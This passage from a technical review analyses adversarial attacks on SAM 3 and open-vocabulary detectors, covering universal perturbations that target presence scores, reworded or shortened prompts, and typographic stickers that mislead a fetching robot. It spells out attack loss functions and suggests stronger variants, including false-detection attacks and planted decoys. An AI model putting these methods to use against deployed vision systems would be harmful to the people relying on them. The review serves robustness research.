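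The gap between 8 and 78 per cent can't be attributed to the models alone. The attack on SAM 3 used a universal perturbation computed from still images, while the attack on SAM 2.1 used one tailored to each video. The prompts, scores and clip lengths also differed. Testing SAM 3 with a tailored attack on the first frame, followed by clean frames, would help show how much protection its detector provides.

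A person watching the video could try to correct the error by clicking on a later frame. Ravi and colleagues say this usually restores an object that SAM 2 has lost in ordinary use, and in their example a single click is enough. After an attack, though, the corrupted first frame may still be in memory alongside the new click, and none of these studies reports whether the correction would last.

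## What changes when the segmentation model takes words?

With a click prompt, SAM only has to outline the object at that point. A text prompt such as "dog" also requires SAM 3 to decide whether the image contains a dog, and if it wrongly decides that there is none, every dog disappears from the output at once. Two attacks from 2026 target text prompts, each with a universal perturbation. The first, published in August, removed about two-thirds of SAM 3's accuracy, and the second, published in September, removed nearly all of it. But the two studies report sharply different results for how well older attacks work on SAM 3, and neither shows that the decision about presence is the model's weak point.

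### How SAM 3 scores a candidate

SAM 3's image encoder turns an image of 1,008 by 1,008 pixels into a 72-by-72 grid of vectors that doesn't depend on the phrase. A text encoder processes the phrase, and six further layers blend the result into the grid. The detector then uses the blended grid to produce 200 candidates, each with a box, a mask and a raw score for how well it matches the phrase. SAM 3 therefore resembles OWL-ViT up to the end of the image encoder and GLIP after it.

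Carion and colleagues added one more vector, the presence token, which the detector processes alongside the 200 candidates. It yields a single raw number, p, for the whole picture. If ℓᵢ is the raw score of candidate i, its final score is

sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) × σ(p)

where σ converts raw scores to probabilities, as in GLIP. The product follows from the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The chance that a candidate is a dog equals the chance that it is a dog given that the picture has one, multiplied by the chance that the picture has one.

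Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a cat, and the operator types "dog". The candidates on the two dogs have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, the candidate on the cat has 0.04, and the presence score is 0.95. Multiplying each probability by the presence score gives final scores of 0.855, 0.76 and 0.038. With the usual threshold of 0.5, SAM 3 outlines both dogs. If an attack lowers the presence score to 0.50 and changes nothing else, the final scores become 0.45, 0.40 and 0.02, and SAM 3 outlines nothing. At that presence score, even a candidate that matches the word very well falls below the threshold, because its own probability is always below 1.

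The model separates recognising an object from locating it because recognition benefits from the context of the whole picture, whereas a candidate has to concentrate on one small area. Meta's description of the released model credits the presence token with helping to separate similar prompts, such as Carion and colleagues' "a player in white" and "a player in red". The measured gain is modest. In shorter training runs, the token raised the correlation for judging presence from 0.77 to 0.82 and cgF1 from 50.7 to 52.2, but the score for finding and outlining instances fell slightly, from 0.654 to 0.634. Training on "hard negatives", phrases for which an earlier SAM 3 had outlined something that wasn't there, made a bigger difference, raising the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 with 30 of them per picture.

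SAM 3 skips this decision when a user clicks on an object in a single picture or draws a box around it. It sets the presence score to 1, since the user has already established that the object is there. An attack that only lowered the presence score would have no effect on such a prompt.

The presence score can suppress correct candidates even when nobody has attacked the image. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) gave SAM 3 the phrase "camouflaged object" for COD10K, a collection of photographs of camouflaged animals and other objects. The model reported something in only 2 per cent of the photographs, and the IoU was 0.010. When they set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, the IoU rose to 0.469. The model's candidates had located many of the objects, but a low presence score had suppressed those candidates.

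### Universal Concept Disruption, term by term

Wang and colleagues designed their attack, Universal Concept Disruption, around the scoring rule. The attacker has SAM 3's weights and computes the perturbation from pairs of pictures and noun phrases, which worked better in their tests than grids of clicks. The quantity to minimise has four terms:

J = 0.5 L_score + 0.15 L_area + 0.5 L_Dice − D_feat

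The score term takes the ten candidates with the highest final scores and averages the amount by which each exceeds a margin m:

L_score = (1/10) Σ max(sᵢ − m, 0)

Because sᵢ is the product of the candidate's own score and the presence score, the attack can reduce it by lowering either score or both. As in the loss for detector misses, the "max" leaves out candidates already below the margin.

The other output terms apply to the surviving candidates. L_area is the share of the picture that a mask covers, averaged over the three highest-scoring candidates. L_Dice measures how much each of those masks overlaps with the masks from the clean picture. The Dice overlap of two masks is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. Suppose a dog's mask covers 60,000 pixels, and the attack shrinks it to 20,000 pixels inside the original. The Dice overlap falls from 1 to 40,000/80,000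 = 0.5. If the mask instead keeps its size but moves to the pavement, the overlap falls to zero while the area stays the same. The area term therefore pushes towards a miss, while the Dice term also rewards a mislocation. The attack compares each altered mask with whichever clean mask overlaps it most, so moving one dog's mask onto the other dog doesn't help.

The area term has little influence on an object of this size. The dog's mask covers 6 per cent of a picture of about a million pixels, and shrinking it to 2 per cent reduces J by only 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.006. The same change reduces the Dice term's contribution by 0.25 for that mask, before averaging over the three candidates. When both terms are averaged in the same way, the reduction from the Dice term is about 40 times as large.

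The last term ignores the phrase. It compares the image encoder's output for the altered picture with its output for the clean one:

D_feat = ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖² / ‖F(x)‖²

If the clean features were (3, 4) and the perturbation changed them to (3, −1), D_feat would be 25/25 = 1. The minus sign in J means the attack makes this distance as large as it can. Apart from the division, this is how Croce and Hein attack SAM's encoder. D_feat can also change the total more than the three output terms can, because they add up to at most 1.15 and D_feat has no such limit. Wang and colleagues found that removing D_feat weakened the attack more than removing any other term.

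The perturbation was tested at 8/255 on samples of 100 pictures from each of five datasets, with the sampling repeated three times. One of these, SA-Co Gold, is part of the benchmark that Meta built for SAM 3. LVIS and OpenImages use category names, and RefCOCO and PhraseCut use descriptive phrases.

| Dataset | Mask AP without attack | Mask AP after attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Co Gold | 65.68 | 18.69 | 28% |
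| LVIS | 64.00 | 30.51 | 48% |
| RefCOCO | 57.30 | 13.77 | 24% |
| PhraseCut | 34.34 | 9.44 | 27% |
| OpenImages | 75.85 | 21.23 | 28% |
| Average | 59.43 | 18.73 | 32% |

SAM 3 kept the most accuracy on LVIS, although half of the 100 pictures used to train the attack came from that dataset. The attack evidently doesn't depend on training on similar pictures. It also worked on SAM 3.1, an updated version of the model, and three simple defences did little to restore accuracy.

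The effect grows sharply with the perturbation budget. Average AP fell by less than 3 points to 56.73 at 4/255, to 18.73 at 8/255, and to 5.81 at 16/255. Croce and Hein's universal perturbation removed two-thirds of the original SAM's accuracy at 4/255, so SAM 3 looks considerably more robust at that budget.

Part of this robustness may come from how Wang and colleagues ran the optimisation. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.03 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, which is 7.65/255. Adam initially changes each value by about the learning rate. With a budget of 4/255, the allowed range runs from −4/255 to 4/255, so one such step nearly crosses it. If they kept the same rate for every budget, the search at 4/255 was very coarse, and smaller steps might have found a more damaging perturbation.

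### Is the presence score the weak point?

Wang and colleagues describe the presence score as "a novel and critical universal attack surface". The idea is plausible because one number controls every candidate. Their own comparison of targets doesn't support it very well:

| Target of the attack | Average mask AP | Average cgF1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| Presence score only | 57.34 | 45.03 |
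| Candidate scores only | 37.45 | 32.33 |
| Both | 18.73 | 20.49 |

Attacking the presence score alone lowered SAM 3's AP by about 2 points, while attacking the candidates alone lowered it by 22. This suggests that the candidates are the more vulnerable part.

The scoring rule gives some reason to expect the combined attack to do best, because neither score has to move as far when both are lowered. In the example with the two dogs, the better candidate has a raw score of 2.20 and the raw presence score is 2.94. To bring the final score below 0.5, an attacker can lower the presence score by 2.72, lower the candidate's score by 2.09, or lower both by about 1.64. This doesn't explain why the presence attack was so weak, since the presence score has to fall only moderately further than the candidate's, and lowering it would remove both dogs at once.

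One possible explanation is that SAM 3's presence score is hard to change when it is already close to 1, because the curve σ flattens there. At a probability of 0.90, a small change in the raw score changes the probability by 0.09 times as much, but at 0.99 the factor is only 0.0099. If the presence-only attack minimised the probability, as the full score term does, the pictures with the highest presence probabilities would have contributed least to the shared perturbation. The attack's 200 updates may have been too few to overcome this.

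It is also unclear whether the single-target runs included the feature term. If they did, the result for presence alone is very strange, because the term that mattered most in the full attack would have had almost no effect. If they didn't, the step from 37.45 to 18.73 compares a one-part attack with a four-part one, and much of the improvement could come from the feature term rather than from combining the two scores.

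Wu and colleagues' test shows that a low presence score suppresses everything, including objects that the candidates have located. But they tested unusual phrases that SAM 3 rejects anyway, so their result doesn't show that a perturbation can easily force the score down for a dog in plain view. A direct check would be to attack SAM 3, set the presence score to 1 and count how many objects return. Many would return if the attack worked mainly by lowering the presence score, but few would if it had ruined the encoder's features, because that would damage the candidates as well. Neither of the two attack studies reports this check.

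### AdvPCS and the hardest prompt

The second attack, AdvPCS, comes from *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*. Its perturbation has to work for clicks, boxes and phrases, so the researchers look for the version of each prompt that is hardest to defeat. A language model writes several alternatives to the phrase with a similar meaning, and the attack uses the one that gets the highest score from SAM 3 for the object's existence. The attack also tries clicks towards the left, centre and right of the object, and tries the object's exact box and versions enlarged by 15 and 30 per cent.

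Suppose "dog", "canine" and "pet dog" have raw presence scores of 2.9, 1.5 and 3.4. The attack works on "pet dog". A perturbation that pushes 3.4 below the threshold will probably push the other two below it as well, since all three phrases draw on the same image features. The attacker is solving

min over δ, max over prompts p, of score(x + δ, p)

This simplifies the researchers' objective. They write the objective with a segmentation loss, but the procedure they describe selects prompts by the detector's confidence.

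For the selected phrase, click and box, the attack then pushes the raw scores towards a low target τ:

L_global = (r_text − τ)² + (r_click − τ)² + (r_box − τ)²

Here r is the raw presence score for each type of prompt. A second loss, L_local, does the same for the candidates' raw scores, with five times the weight on boxes because they proved harder to attack. The target is τ = log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, which is a probability of 1 per cent. If the presence score and a candidate's score both reach this target, the final score is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

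A third loss penalises differences between the candidates' probabilities under the three types of prompt, to keep the attack from succeeding against phrases but failing against boxes. For videos, AdvPCS adds the loss on memory changes described earlier.

Using raw scores gives the attack a large gradient however certain SAM 3 is, which is an advantage over Universal Concept Disruption's score term. In the two-dog example, the raw presence score of 2.94 is 7.5 away from its target, and the gradient of the squared distance grows with that gap. The drawback is that the attack spends some of its effort raising scores that were already below the target if L_local covers all 200 candidates. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with ClipMSE.

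The researchers computed and tested the perturbation on SA-Co, with a budget of 10/255. Their headline result for text prompts is an average over three models:

| Model | Videos, without attack | Videos, after attack | Stills, without attack | Stills, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 68.48 | 0.00 | 87.54 | 0.07 |
| SAM 3.1 | 68.73 | 1.32 | 72.65 | 0.61 |
| EfficientSAM3 | 73.52 | 12.50 | 75.06 | 11.19 |
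| Average | 70.24 | 4.61 | 78.42 | 3.96 |

The scores are mIoU in per cent. Text-prompted segmentation failed completely on SAM 3. Most of the remaining score comes from EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate the SAM family.

The text prompts were tested only on SA-Co, the same collection that supplied the training frames. The discussion of these results also gives averages of 17.48 per cent on YouTube-VOS and 25.90 per cent on DAVIS, apparently for text prompts, but the results table lists those figures under clicks. There is better evidence that Universal Concept Disruption works on phrases and pictures from elsewhere.

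AdvPCS doesn't settle the question about presence either. The researchers chose their target after running three older attacks on SAM 3 and seeing that segmentation got worse as the detector became less confident that the object existed. We would expect the same pattern from any attack that hides the object, including one that only ruins the encoder's features. Removing either L_global or L_local weakened AdvPCS, so both parts help, but this doesn't show what an attack on presence alone could achieve with the researchers' longer training and raw scores.

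### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies ran UAP-SAM2, the attack on SAM 2 from *Vanish into Thin Air*, against SAM 3 and got very different results. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced AP only from 59.43 to 56.82. In the AdvPCS study, it reduced mIoU for text prompts from 68.48 to 1.18 per cent. Results for the region attack by Shen and colleagues also varied widely. It removed 2 per cent of SAM 3's accuracy in the first study and 76 per cent in the second.

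| | Universal Concept Disruption | AdvPCS |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| Training pictures | 50 from LVIS and 50 from SA-Co Silver | 1,500 frames from SA-Co |
| Training length | One epoch, two updates per picture | 15 epochs |
| Test for text prompts | Stills from five datasets | Videos and stills from SA-Co |
| Measure | Mask AP | mIoU |
| SAM 3 without attack | 59.43 | 68.48 (videos) |
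| SAM 3 after UAP-SAM2 | 56.82 | 1.18 (videos) |
| SAM 3 after the study's own attack | 18.73 | 0.00 (videos) |

The different measures can't explain this. AP and mIoU treat missed objects differently, but a model that has lost nearly all its masks will score close to zero on both. SAM 3's AP of 56.82 means it still found most of what it had found before.

The choice of test images also explains little. SA-Co Gold is the closest match to the AdvPCS test, and on it Wang and colleagues measured an AP of 57.30 after UAP-SAM2, compared with 65.68 without an attack. That loss is larger than on the other datasets but far from a collapse. The use of video isn't responsible either, because UAP-SAM2 also severely reduced performance on still images in the AdvPCS study.

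The small difference in budget between 8/255 and 10/255 could have a large effect. Universal Concept Disruption went from almost harmless at 4/255 to very damaging at 8/255. If UAP-SAM2 has a similar turning point at a slightly higher budget, the extra 2/255 might be enough to reach it. But AdvPCS already reduced mIoU significantly at 4/255, where Universal Concept Disruption had little effect, so the two set-ups also differ in something other than budget.

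Training length is the most likely cause. Wang and colleagues made 200 updates, while 15 epochs over 1,500 frames means processing a frame 22,500 times, more than a hundred times as many. The AdvPCS attack improved rapidly over the early epochs and levelled off only after about 15. An attack stopped after one epoch, on a fifteenth as many images, would probably look much weaker than it is.

The way each team adapted UAP-SAM2 may also have contributed. One of its losses compares successive video frames, which a set of unrelated still images doesn't have. Six of the eight AdvPCS researchers had also worked on UAP-SAM2, so they knew how to make it perform well, while Wang and colleagues had to fit it into a training schedule chosen for a different attack.

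For fairness, each team gave every attack in its comparison the same schedule. This equalises computing time, but a short schedule favours attacks that learn quickly. Wang and colleagues' claim to the strongest attack therefore applies only to 200 updates at 8/255. Even there, the lead is small. GRAT, a 2024 attack designed to carry over from SAM to models adapted from it, left an average AP of 21.76, only 3 points above theirs, and they do not report how much such averages vary between samples.

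AdvPCS's ranking for text prompts has a different problem. AdvPCS reduced mIoU to 0.00 and UAP-SAM2 reduced it to 1.18. Both are so close to zero that the gap is weak evidence about which attack is stronger. The comparison also left out GRAT, the main rival in the other study, and Universal Concept Disruption itself. No published result shows which of the two new attacks would be stronger if both were trained until they stopped improving.

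The average AP of 18.73 is a poor estimate of SAM 3's worst case under attack. It comes from an attack trained briefly on 100 images, and an attacker who trained for longer using the public weights could probably lower the AP further with the same perturbation budget.

### Objects that aren't there

Both attacks aim to cause misses. Wang and colleagues deliberately did not try to make SAM 3 report absent objects, because their losses shrink or displace a mask, and a picture with no truck has no truck mask to change. Their perturbation could even help SAM 3 with prompts for absent objects, since a lower presence score makes it more likely to answer correctly that there is no truck. Their cgF1 scores include absent phrases, but the paper gives only the final product, so readers can't tell how often the attacked model reported something that wasn't there.

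The presence score may matter more for this goal than for causing misses. During training, SAM 3 adjusts the candidates' match scores only on pictures that contain the named thing. Training therefore doesn't lower the candidates' scores when there is no truck, and the presence score has to reject them. Suppose the best candidate for "truck" is a delivery box on the pavement with a match score of 0.70, and the presence score is 0.02. The final score is their product, 0.014. If an attacker raised the presence score to 0.75, the final score would rise to 0.525, and SAM 3 would outline the box as a truck without any change to the candidate.

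Wu and colleagues measured how much SAM 3 relies on the presence score to reject absent concepts. The model correctly returned nothing for 99.6 per cent of them, but for only 22.4 per cent when the score was fixed at 1. These figures are averages over three test sets, two of which use the vague phrases "camouflaged object" or "salient object", which could fit many things. Candidates might match a concrete word such as "truck" less readily. Wu and colleagues also set the score by hand, which an attacker who can only alter the picture can't do.

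Raising the presence score by altering the picture could be difficult. In the truck example, the raw score has to rise by about 5.0, whereas a fall of 2.7 hides the better dog. SAM 3 was also trained on hard negatives to reject phrases that nearly fit a picture, though this training didn't cover pictures that an attacker has altered to make the phrases fit. It isn't known whether a perturbation within 8/255 can overcome that training. An attacker with the weights could test this by reversing the sign of the presence loss and using phrases for things that aren't in the picture.

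## Can the wording of a prompt alone cause a failure?

Yes, on unaltered photographs, a shorter or slightly reworded description can make a model pick the wrong object, and detectors often accept a description with one wrong detail. Most published failures are natural errors, found with test phrases that researchers wrote to expose weaknesses. The researchers did not search for the most harmful wording, so the results only suggest what an attacker could achieve.

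Someone who controls the prompt can replace "truck" with "cat", and the detector will report no trucks. An attacker needs a subtler rewording only if someone reviews the prompts. An honest user can also choose the same bad wording by accident. That is a natural error, and it becomes an attack only if someone can cause it deliberately, for example by placing a decoy that nearly fits the user's description. An attacker can also leave the prompt unchanged and put a written word in front of the camera, hoping that the model will treat the word as evidence of the object it names.

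### Shorter descriptions of the same object

*Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces PEELING, a method that removes redundant details from an object's description and tests whether a model still finds the object. In one example, the original description is "A white bird stands behind two brown birds". The picture has only one white bird, so "A white bird" is enough to identify it.

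PEELING first uses ChatGPT to split the sentence into the object ("bird") and its properties ("white" and "stands behind two brown birds"). It then builds shorter versions from the object alone or with some of its properties. Some of these fit more than one object. For example, without the red shirt, "a man in a red shirt jumping on a skateboard" fits two men in the picture. PEELING therefore asks a question-answering model how many such objects are in the picture, whether there is more than one, and whether any is a reflection. It keeps a version only if all three answers are correct. Finally, it translates the phrase into German and back, swaps a word for a synonym and adds a typing error.

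Chang and colleagues tested one model, OFA-VG, which answers a phrase with a single box. They counted a box as correct at the usual minimum IoU of 0.5. The failures are mislocations. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns give the share of the original accuracy that the model lost.

| Source of phrases | Original accuracy | Accuracy after all changes | Lost to shortening alone | Lost to rewriting alone | Lost to both |
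|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 89.3 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 23.9 |
| RefCOCO+ | 84.4 | 64.0 | 14.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.5 | 72.7 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 16.0 |

Shortening the prompt alone lowers performance by 11.1 per cent on average, about the same as the 11.2 per cent from an older tool that substitutes words. Much of the overall loss therefore comes from the translation, synonyms and typing errors. In one case, "blue bag with a D logo" became "blue hamdbag", and the model apparently ignored "blue".

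Some of the failures may also come from flaws in the test. When people checked samples of the final phrases, about 8 per cent no longer identified the right object. The accuracy figures also aren't fully comparable, because the original accuracy covers the whole test set, while the altered phrases come only from sentences with something to remove. In a manual check, just under half of the sentences had a redundant property.

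On the other hand, PEELING generates its phrases without querying OFA-VG. An attacker who could query the model would probably achieve a higher failure rate by trying many reasonable phrases and keeping one that failed. Retraining can reduce the weakness. After Chang and colleagues retrained OFA-VG on four-fifths of the altered RefCOCO+ phrases, its accuracy on the rest rose from 64.0 to 86.9 per cent.

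### One wrong detail

*The devil is in the fine-grained details*, a 2024 conference paper by Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues, tests open-vocabulary detectors directly with a benchmark called FG-OVD. The benchmark uses objects annotated with colours, materials, patterns and degrees of transparency. A language model turns each annotation into a sentence, such as "A lamp with a white plastic shade and a grey metal pipe". Swapping "plastic" for "velvet" gives a false version. The detector receives the true sentence and five false ones, and only its most confident label for the object counts.

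The table shows mAP. In the first column of scores, the false sentences describe unrelated objects. In the other columns, they describe the same object with three, two or one of its attributes changed. The detector Detic learned many of its categories from pictures labelled as a whole, without boxes.

| Detector | Unrelated | Three changed | Two changed | One changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT (large) | 65.1 | 44.0 | 39.3 | 26.5 |
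| OWLv2 (large) | 63.2 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 25.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 62.7 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 16.6 |
| Detic | 69.7 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 11.5 |

Detic has the highest score in the first column and the lowest in the last. If it located objects equally well but picked one of the six sentences at random, its score would be about a sixth of 69.7, or 11.6. This is a rough estimate because mAP isn't simply the share of correct choices, but Detic seems to get almost no help from a single attribute. It also scores highest of the detectors tested on the rare categories of LVIS, so a standard benchmark score is a poor guide to this weakness.

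Colour is the easiest attribute for most of the detectors. With two false sentences instead of five, the large OWLv2 scored 53.3 on colour but 12.2 on transparency. Bianchi and colleagues think captions on the web mention colour more often.

They also found that Grounding DINO, which is supposed to separate the descriptions in a prompt at the full stops, sometimes split long sentences in the middle. They avoided this by running the model once per sentence. A user who types several long descriptions into one prompt might not notice that the model is looking for fragments of them.

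### A score that hides wrong labels

Ordinary AP can miss this kind of confusion, as the earlier example of the red and blue cars showed. Yao and colleagues built their benchmark, OVDEval, around such near-miss labels and proposed a corrected score, NMS-AP. The score is named after non-maximum suppression, the usual step for deleting duplicate boxes, and keeps only the most confident box around each real object, whatever its label.

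Suppose a detector produces these four boxes:

| Box around | Label | Confidence | Correct | Kept by NMS-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | "blue car" | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Red car | "red car" | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Blue car | "blue car" | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Blue car | "red car" | 0.5 | No | No |

Ordinary AP treats each label separately. The correct box ranks first for both labels, with 0.6 against 0.5 for "red car" and 0.8 against 0.7 for "blue car". Both labels get a perfect AP, so the mAP is 1.0, even though the detector scores the red car higher as "blue car" than as "red car". NMS-AP deletes both "red car" boxes, which gives that label an AP of zero and lowers the mAP to 0.5. Bianchi and colleagues apply much the same correction in FG-OVD.

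On real pictures, the correction makes little difference for ordinary categories and a large one for descriptions:

| Test | GLIP, AP | GLIP, NMS-AP | Grounding DINO, AP | Grounding DINO, NMS-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO categories | 51.3 | 48.9 | 55.3 | 52.5 |
| Colour | 6.7 | 3.7 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Material | 15.9 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 9.0 |
| Relationship | 33.2 | 10.0 | 35.3 | 10.7 |
| Negation | 51.8 | 29.3 | 67.3 | 52.5 |

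The relationship test changes the verb between a person and an object, and Grounding DINO loses 70 per cent of its apparent score on this test. The negation test creates a false label by removing the word "not" from the true one. GLIP applied both "cat that is sitting" and "cat that is not sitting" to the same cat.

The OVDEval colour scores are much lower than Grounding DINO's 41.0 in FG-OVD, but the results don't contradict each other, because FG-OVD used different pictures and only two false descriptions per object, against an average of five in OVDEval. The tests date from 2023 and 2024, and neither includes SAM 3.

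### Look-alikes and the word "not"

*Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, makes the pictures harder as well as the phrases. Each photograph contains several objects of the same category, at least one of which nearly fits the description. A language model wrote most of the phrases, using only the details needed to identify the target. The benchmark includes only phrases that three people agreed were correct and unambiguous.

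Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a multimodal language model like MiniGPT-v2, got 92.7 per cent of boxes right on RefCOCO but only 58.3 per cent on Ref-Adv. Much of the RefCOCO score is due to easy pictures. The model still got 82.8 per cent right when the words of each phrase were in random order, and 35.1 per cent when "the one" replaced every description. On Ref-Adv, these figures were 41.5 and 21.4 per cent.

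Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, ran Grounding DINO on a public subset of 1,142 Ref-Adv cases. Its accuracy was 19.7 per cent, against 68.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B, the best published single model in their comparison. Judging by the number of look-alikes in the subset, picking a same-category object at random would be right 19 to 27 per cent of the time. Grounding DINO therefore seems to recognise the category but make little use of the rest of the phrase.

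Negation no longer seems to be the main difficulty, at least for the newest language models. Qwen3.6-35B scored 57.5 per cent on the negated phrases and 48.7 per cent on the others, averaged over three IoU thresholds. Perhaps it scored higher on the negated phrases because a phrase like "its color is not silver" identifies the detail that separates the target from its look-alike. The two groups of pictures may also differ in other ways, so these scores don't show that adding "not" helps.

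A model's confidence is a poor guide to these errors. Sato and colleagues asked a smaller Qwen model each question eight times. Its consistent answers were right 85 per cent of the time when at least one of two other models agreed, but only a third of the time when neither did, though there were just 39 such cases.

Confusing look-alikes is also the easiest of these natural errors to turn into an attack. Someone who knows that a robot will fetch "the blue bag with the D logo" can leave another blue bag beside it, without access to the model or the prompt. None of these studies used deliberately placed decoys, but their results suggest that Grounding DINO would often choose the wrong bag.

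### When the object isn't there

FG-OVD and OVDEval always give the detector a true description alongside the false ones. They measure whether it scores the true one higher, but they don't test whether it would return nothing if the prompt described only something absent from the image. Bianchi and colleagues point out that the grounding tasks behind GLIP and Grounding DINO assume that the image contains whatever the sentence describes, so training for those tasks gives a model few examples where the correct output is nothing.

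GLIP's confidence scores in OVDEval suggest that a threshold could reject most errors in which a detector prompted for "truck" labels a cat as one. For common COCO objects, GLIP's wrong labels mostly had low confidence, while its correct ones often had high confidence. In the negation test, however, right and wrong labels had similar confidence, mostly low. If an operator asked only for "cat that is not sitting", a threshold low enough to find such cats would probably also let through many that were sitting.

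*FineCops-Ref* (2024) tests phrases after replacing or swapping one of their parts. When the replaced part was the object, the small version of MM-Grounding-DINO, a retrained Grounding DINO, scored 58.8 at the easiest level and 33.8 at the next, where the pictures contain more easily confused objects. This again suggests that near misses are harder to reject than plainly wrong requests. Neither result shows how often the detector draws a box when asked for a truck in pictures without one, which is the number an operator would most want. For SAM 3, the presence-score tests by Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring this.

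### Words in the scene

CLIP recognizes text in images and often treats a written word as evidence of the thing it names. If someone sticks a handwritten label on an object, CLIP may classify the object as whatever the label names. This is called a typographic attack, and the attacker can carry it out without gradients or a copy of the model, but needs a good guess at what the operator is looking for.

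Words written in an image can also mislead at least one CLIP-based detector, RegionCLIP, which compares regions with category names much as OWL-ViT does. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, a 2023 paper, tested it on COCO and LVIS images with words added inside the object boxes. The words made its labels less accurate even when the researchers supplied the correct boxes, so they impaired recognition and not only the detector's ability to find objects. Placing a learned token before each category name reduced the effect.

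*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested how the error affects a robot's actions. In a simulated home, a robot had to fetch a named object, and the attacker left a sticker with that name on a surface closer to the robot's starting point. Detic drew bounding boxes, and CLIP compared the contents of each box with the name. Without stickers, wanted objects had similarity scores of 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25, so Iranmanesh and Liu set the threshold at 0.28. Stickers with the object's name also scored above 0.28, and they argue that no threshold would accept the object and reject the sticker.

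The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials, or 68 per cent. In 37 of these it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife because the sticker was visible behind it in the same box. The robot also stored the false label in its map of the room, and in several trials it explored elsewhere before coming back for the sticker.

These 59 trials were the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot completed at least every step before the final placement when there was no attack. The selection is reasonable, since a sticker's effect can't be measured if the robot fails to find the cup even without one. But the result applies to a system that Iranmanesh and Liu modified to be vulnerable. The original robot relied on Detic alone, and they added CLIP because they considered Detic immune to written words. They argue that Detic is immune because it doesn't use a shared space for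 images and text, but they report no test. Bianchi and colleagues list Detic among the detectors that represent their categories with text vectors from such a space, so its immunity is an open question. Detic may still be less susceptible to written words than CLIP if its image encoder was never trained to match pictures with captions.

Most research on typographic attacks tests classifiers or models that answer questions. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), for example, covers five CLIP classifiers and several question-answering models, but no detectors. Tests on OWL-ViT are hard to find, although its encoders learned from captioned web images and may also have learned to associate a written word with the object it names. Researchers could test this directly and at little cost by photographing an empty pavement with a card reading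 "truck", then with a card reading an unrelated word, and comparing how often the detector reports a truck.

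## Does an open label set help the attacker or the defender?

Whether an open label set helps the attacker or the defender depends on the kind of error the attacker wants to cause. To hide a truck, an attacker has to defeat every phrase the user might try. This should favour the defender, but perturbations computed on a few phrases often also work on new ones. To cause a false detection, an attacker benefits from a long list of labels, because each label is another chance of an error. But the user chooses the list, and a short one leaves fewer chances than the fixed list of an older detector. There is little evidence either way for attacks that make the model misplace objects.

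### Hiding a truck from every phrase

Suppose a detector gives a truck a score of 0.62 for the word "truck", and the threshold is 0.35. An attacker alters the picture so that the score falls to 0.30, and the detector no longer reports the truck. But the truck still scores 0.41 for "vehicle", so an operator who typed "vehicle", or both words, still gets a box. That box is enough for a robot that only has to avoid obstacles, but not for a camera that counts trucks.

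The attacker has to choose the perturbation before the user types anything. As with clicks, one approach is to minimise the average loss over several likely phrases. Another is to minimise the loss for whichever phrase is hardest to defeat. Suppose the loss is the truck's score, and add a third phrase, "lorry". One perturbation gives scores of 0.30 for "truck", 0.41 for "vehicle" and 0.22 for "lorry", an average of 0.31. A second gives 0.33, 0.34 and 0.32, an average of 0.33. An attacker who minimises the average picks the first, although only the second hides the truck from all three phrases. Wang and colleagues minimise an average in Universal Concept Disruption, while AdvPCS looks for the hardest phrase.

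An open label set helps the defender only if the attacker can't predict which phrases the defender will use. An operator who enters a list of labels once and keeps it for months effectively has a closed-set detector, and an attacker who learns the list can prepare for it. When Li and colleagues put all 80 COCO names into one prompt, their text-based detector scored 49.4 AP, the same as the conventional detector they had converted it from.

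### How much wording matters without an attack

A second phrase can help only if the detector responds to it. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested four detectors on unaltered pictures, using several equivalent names for the same object, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "a photo of a bicycle". The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over 30 categories. The gap is the difference between the best and worst wording for each category.

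| Detector | Average wording, COCO | Worst wording, COCO | Gap, COCO | Gap, LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 75.2 | 60.4 | 23.4 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 47.9 | 19.8 | 12.2 |
| OWLv2 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| YOLO-World | 75.8 | 72.3 | 6.6 | 13.0 |

These gaps depend heavily on the list of wordings. Each COCO category had about six wordings, and with only two per category, chosen at random, Grounding DINO's gap shrinks to 9.5 points. The two people who checked the list agreed about as often as chance would predict on which wordings were equivalent. On the COCO wordings that both accepted from the start, OWL-ViT's gap is 7.7 points instead of 19.8.

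In one picture, OWL-ViT gave the same box around a person a score of 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". At a threshold of 0.10, a user who types "human" misses the person even without an attack, and an attacker has to lower the "person" score by only 0.1 to hide them from a user who types "person".

A second phrase probably helps the defender less when the object is small. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026), mean confidence for the query "a [category]" was 0.520 for large objects and 0.180 for small ones. If a distant truck barely passes the threshold as "truck", a slight perturbation may make the detector miss it whichever phrase is used.

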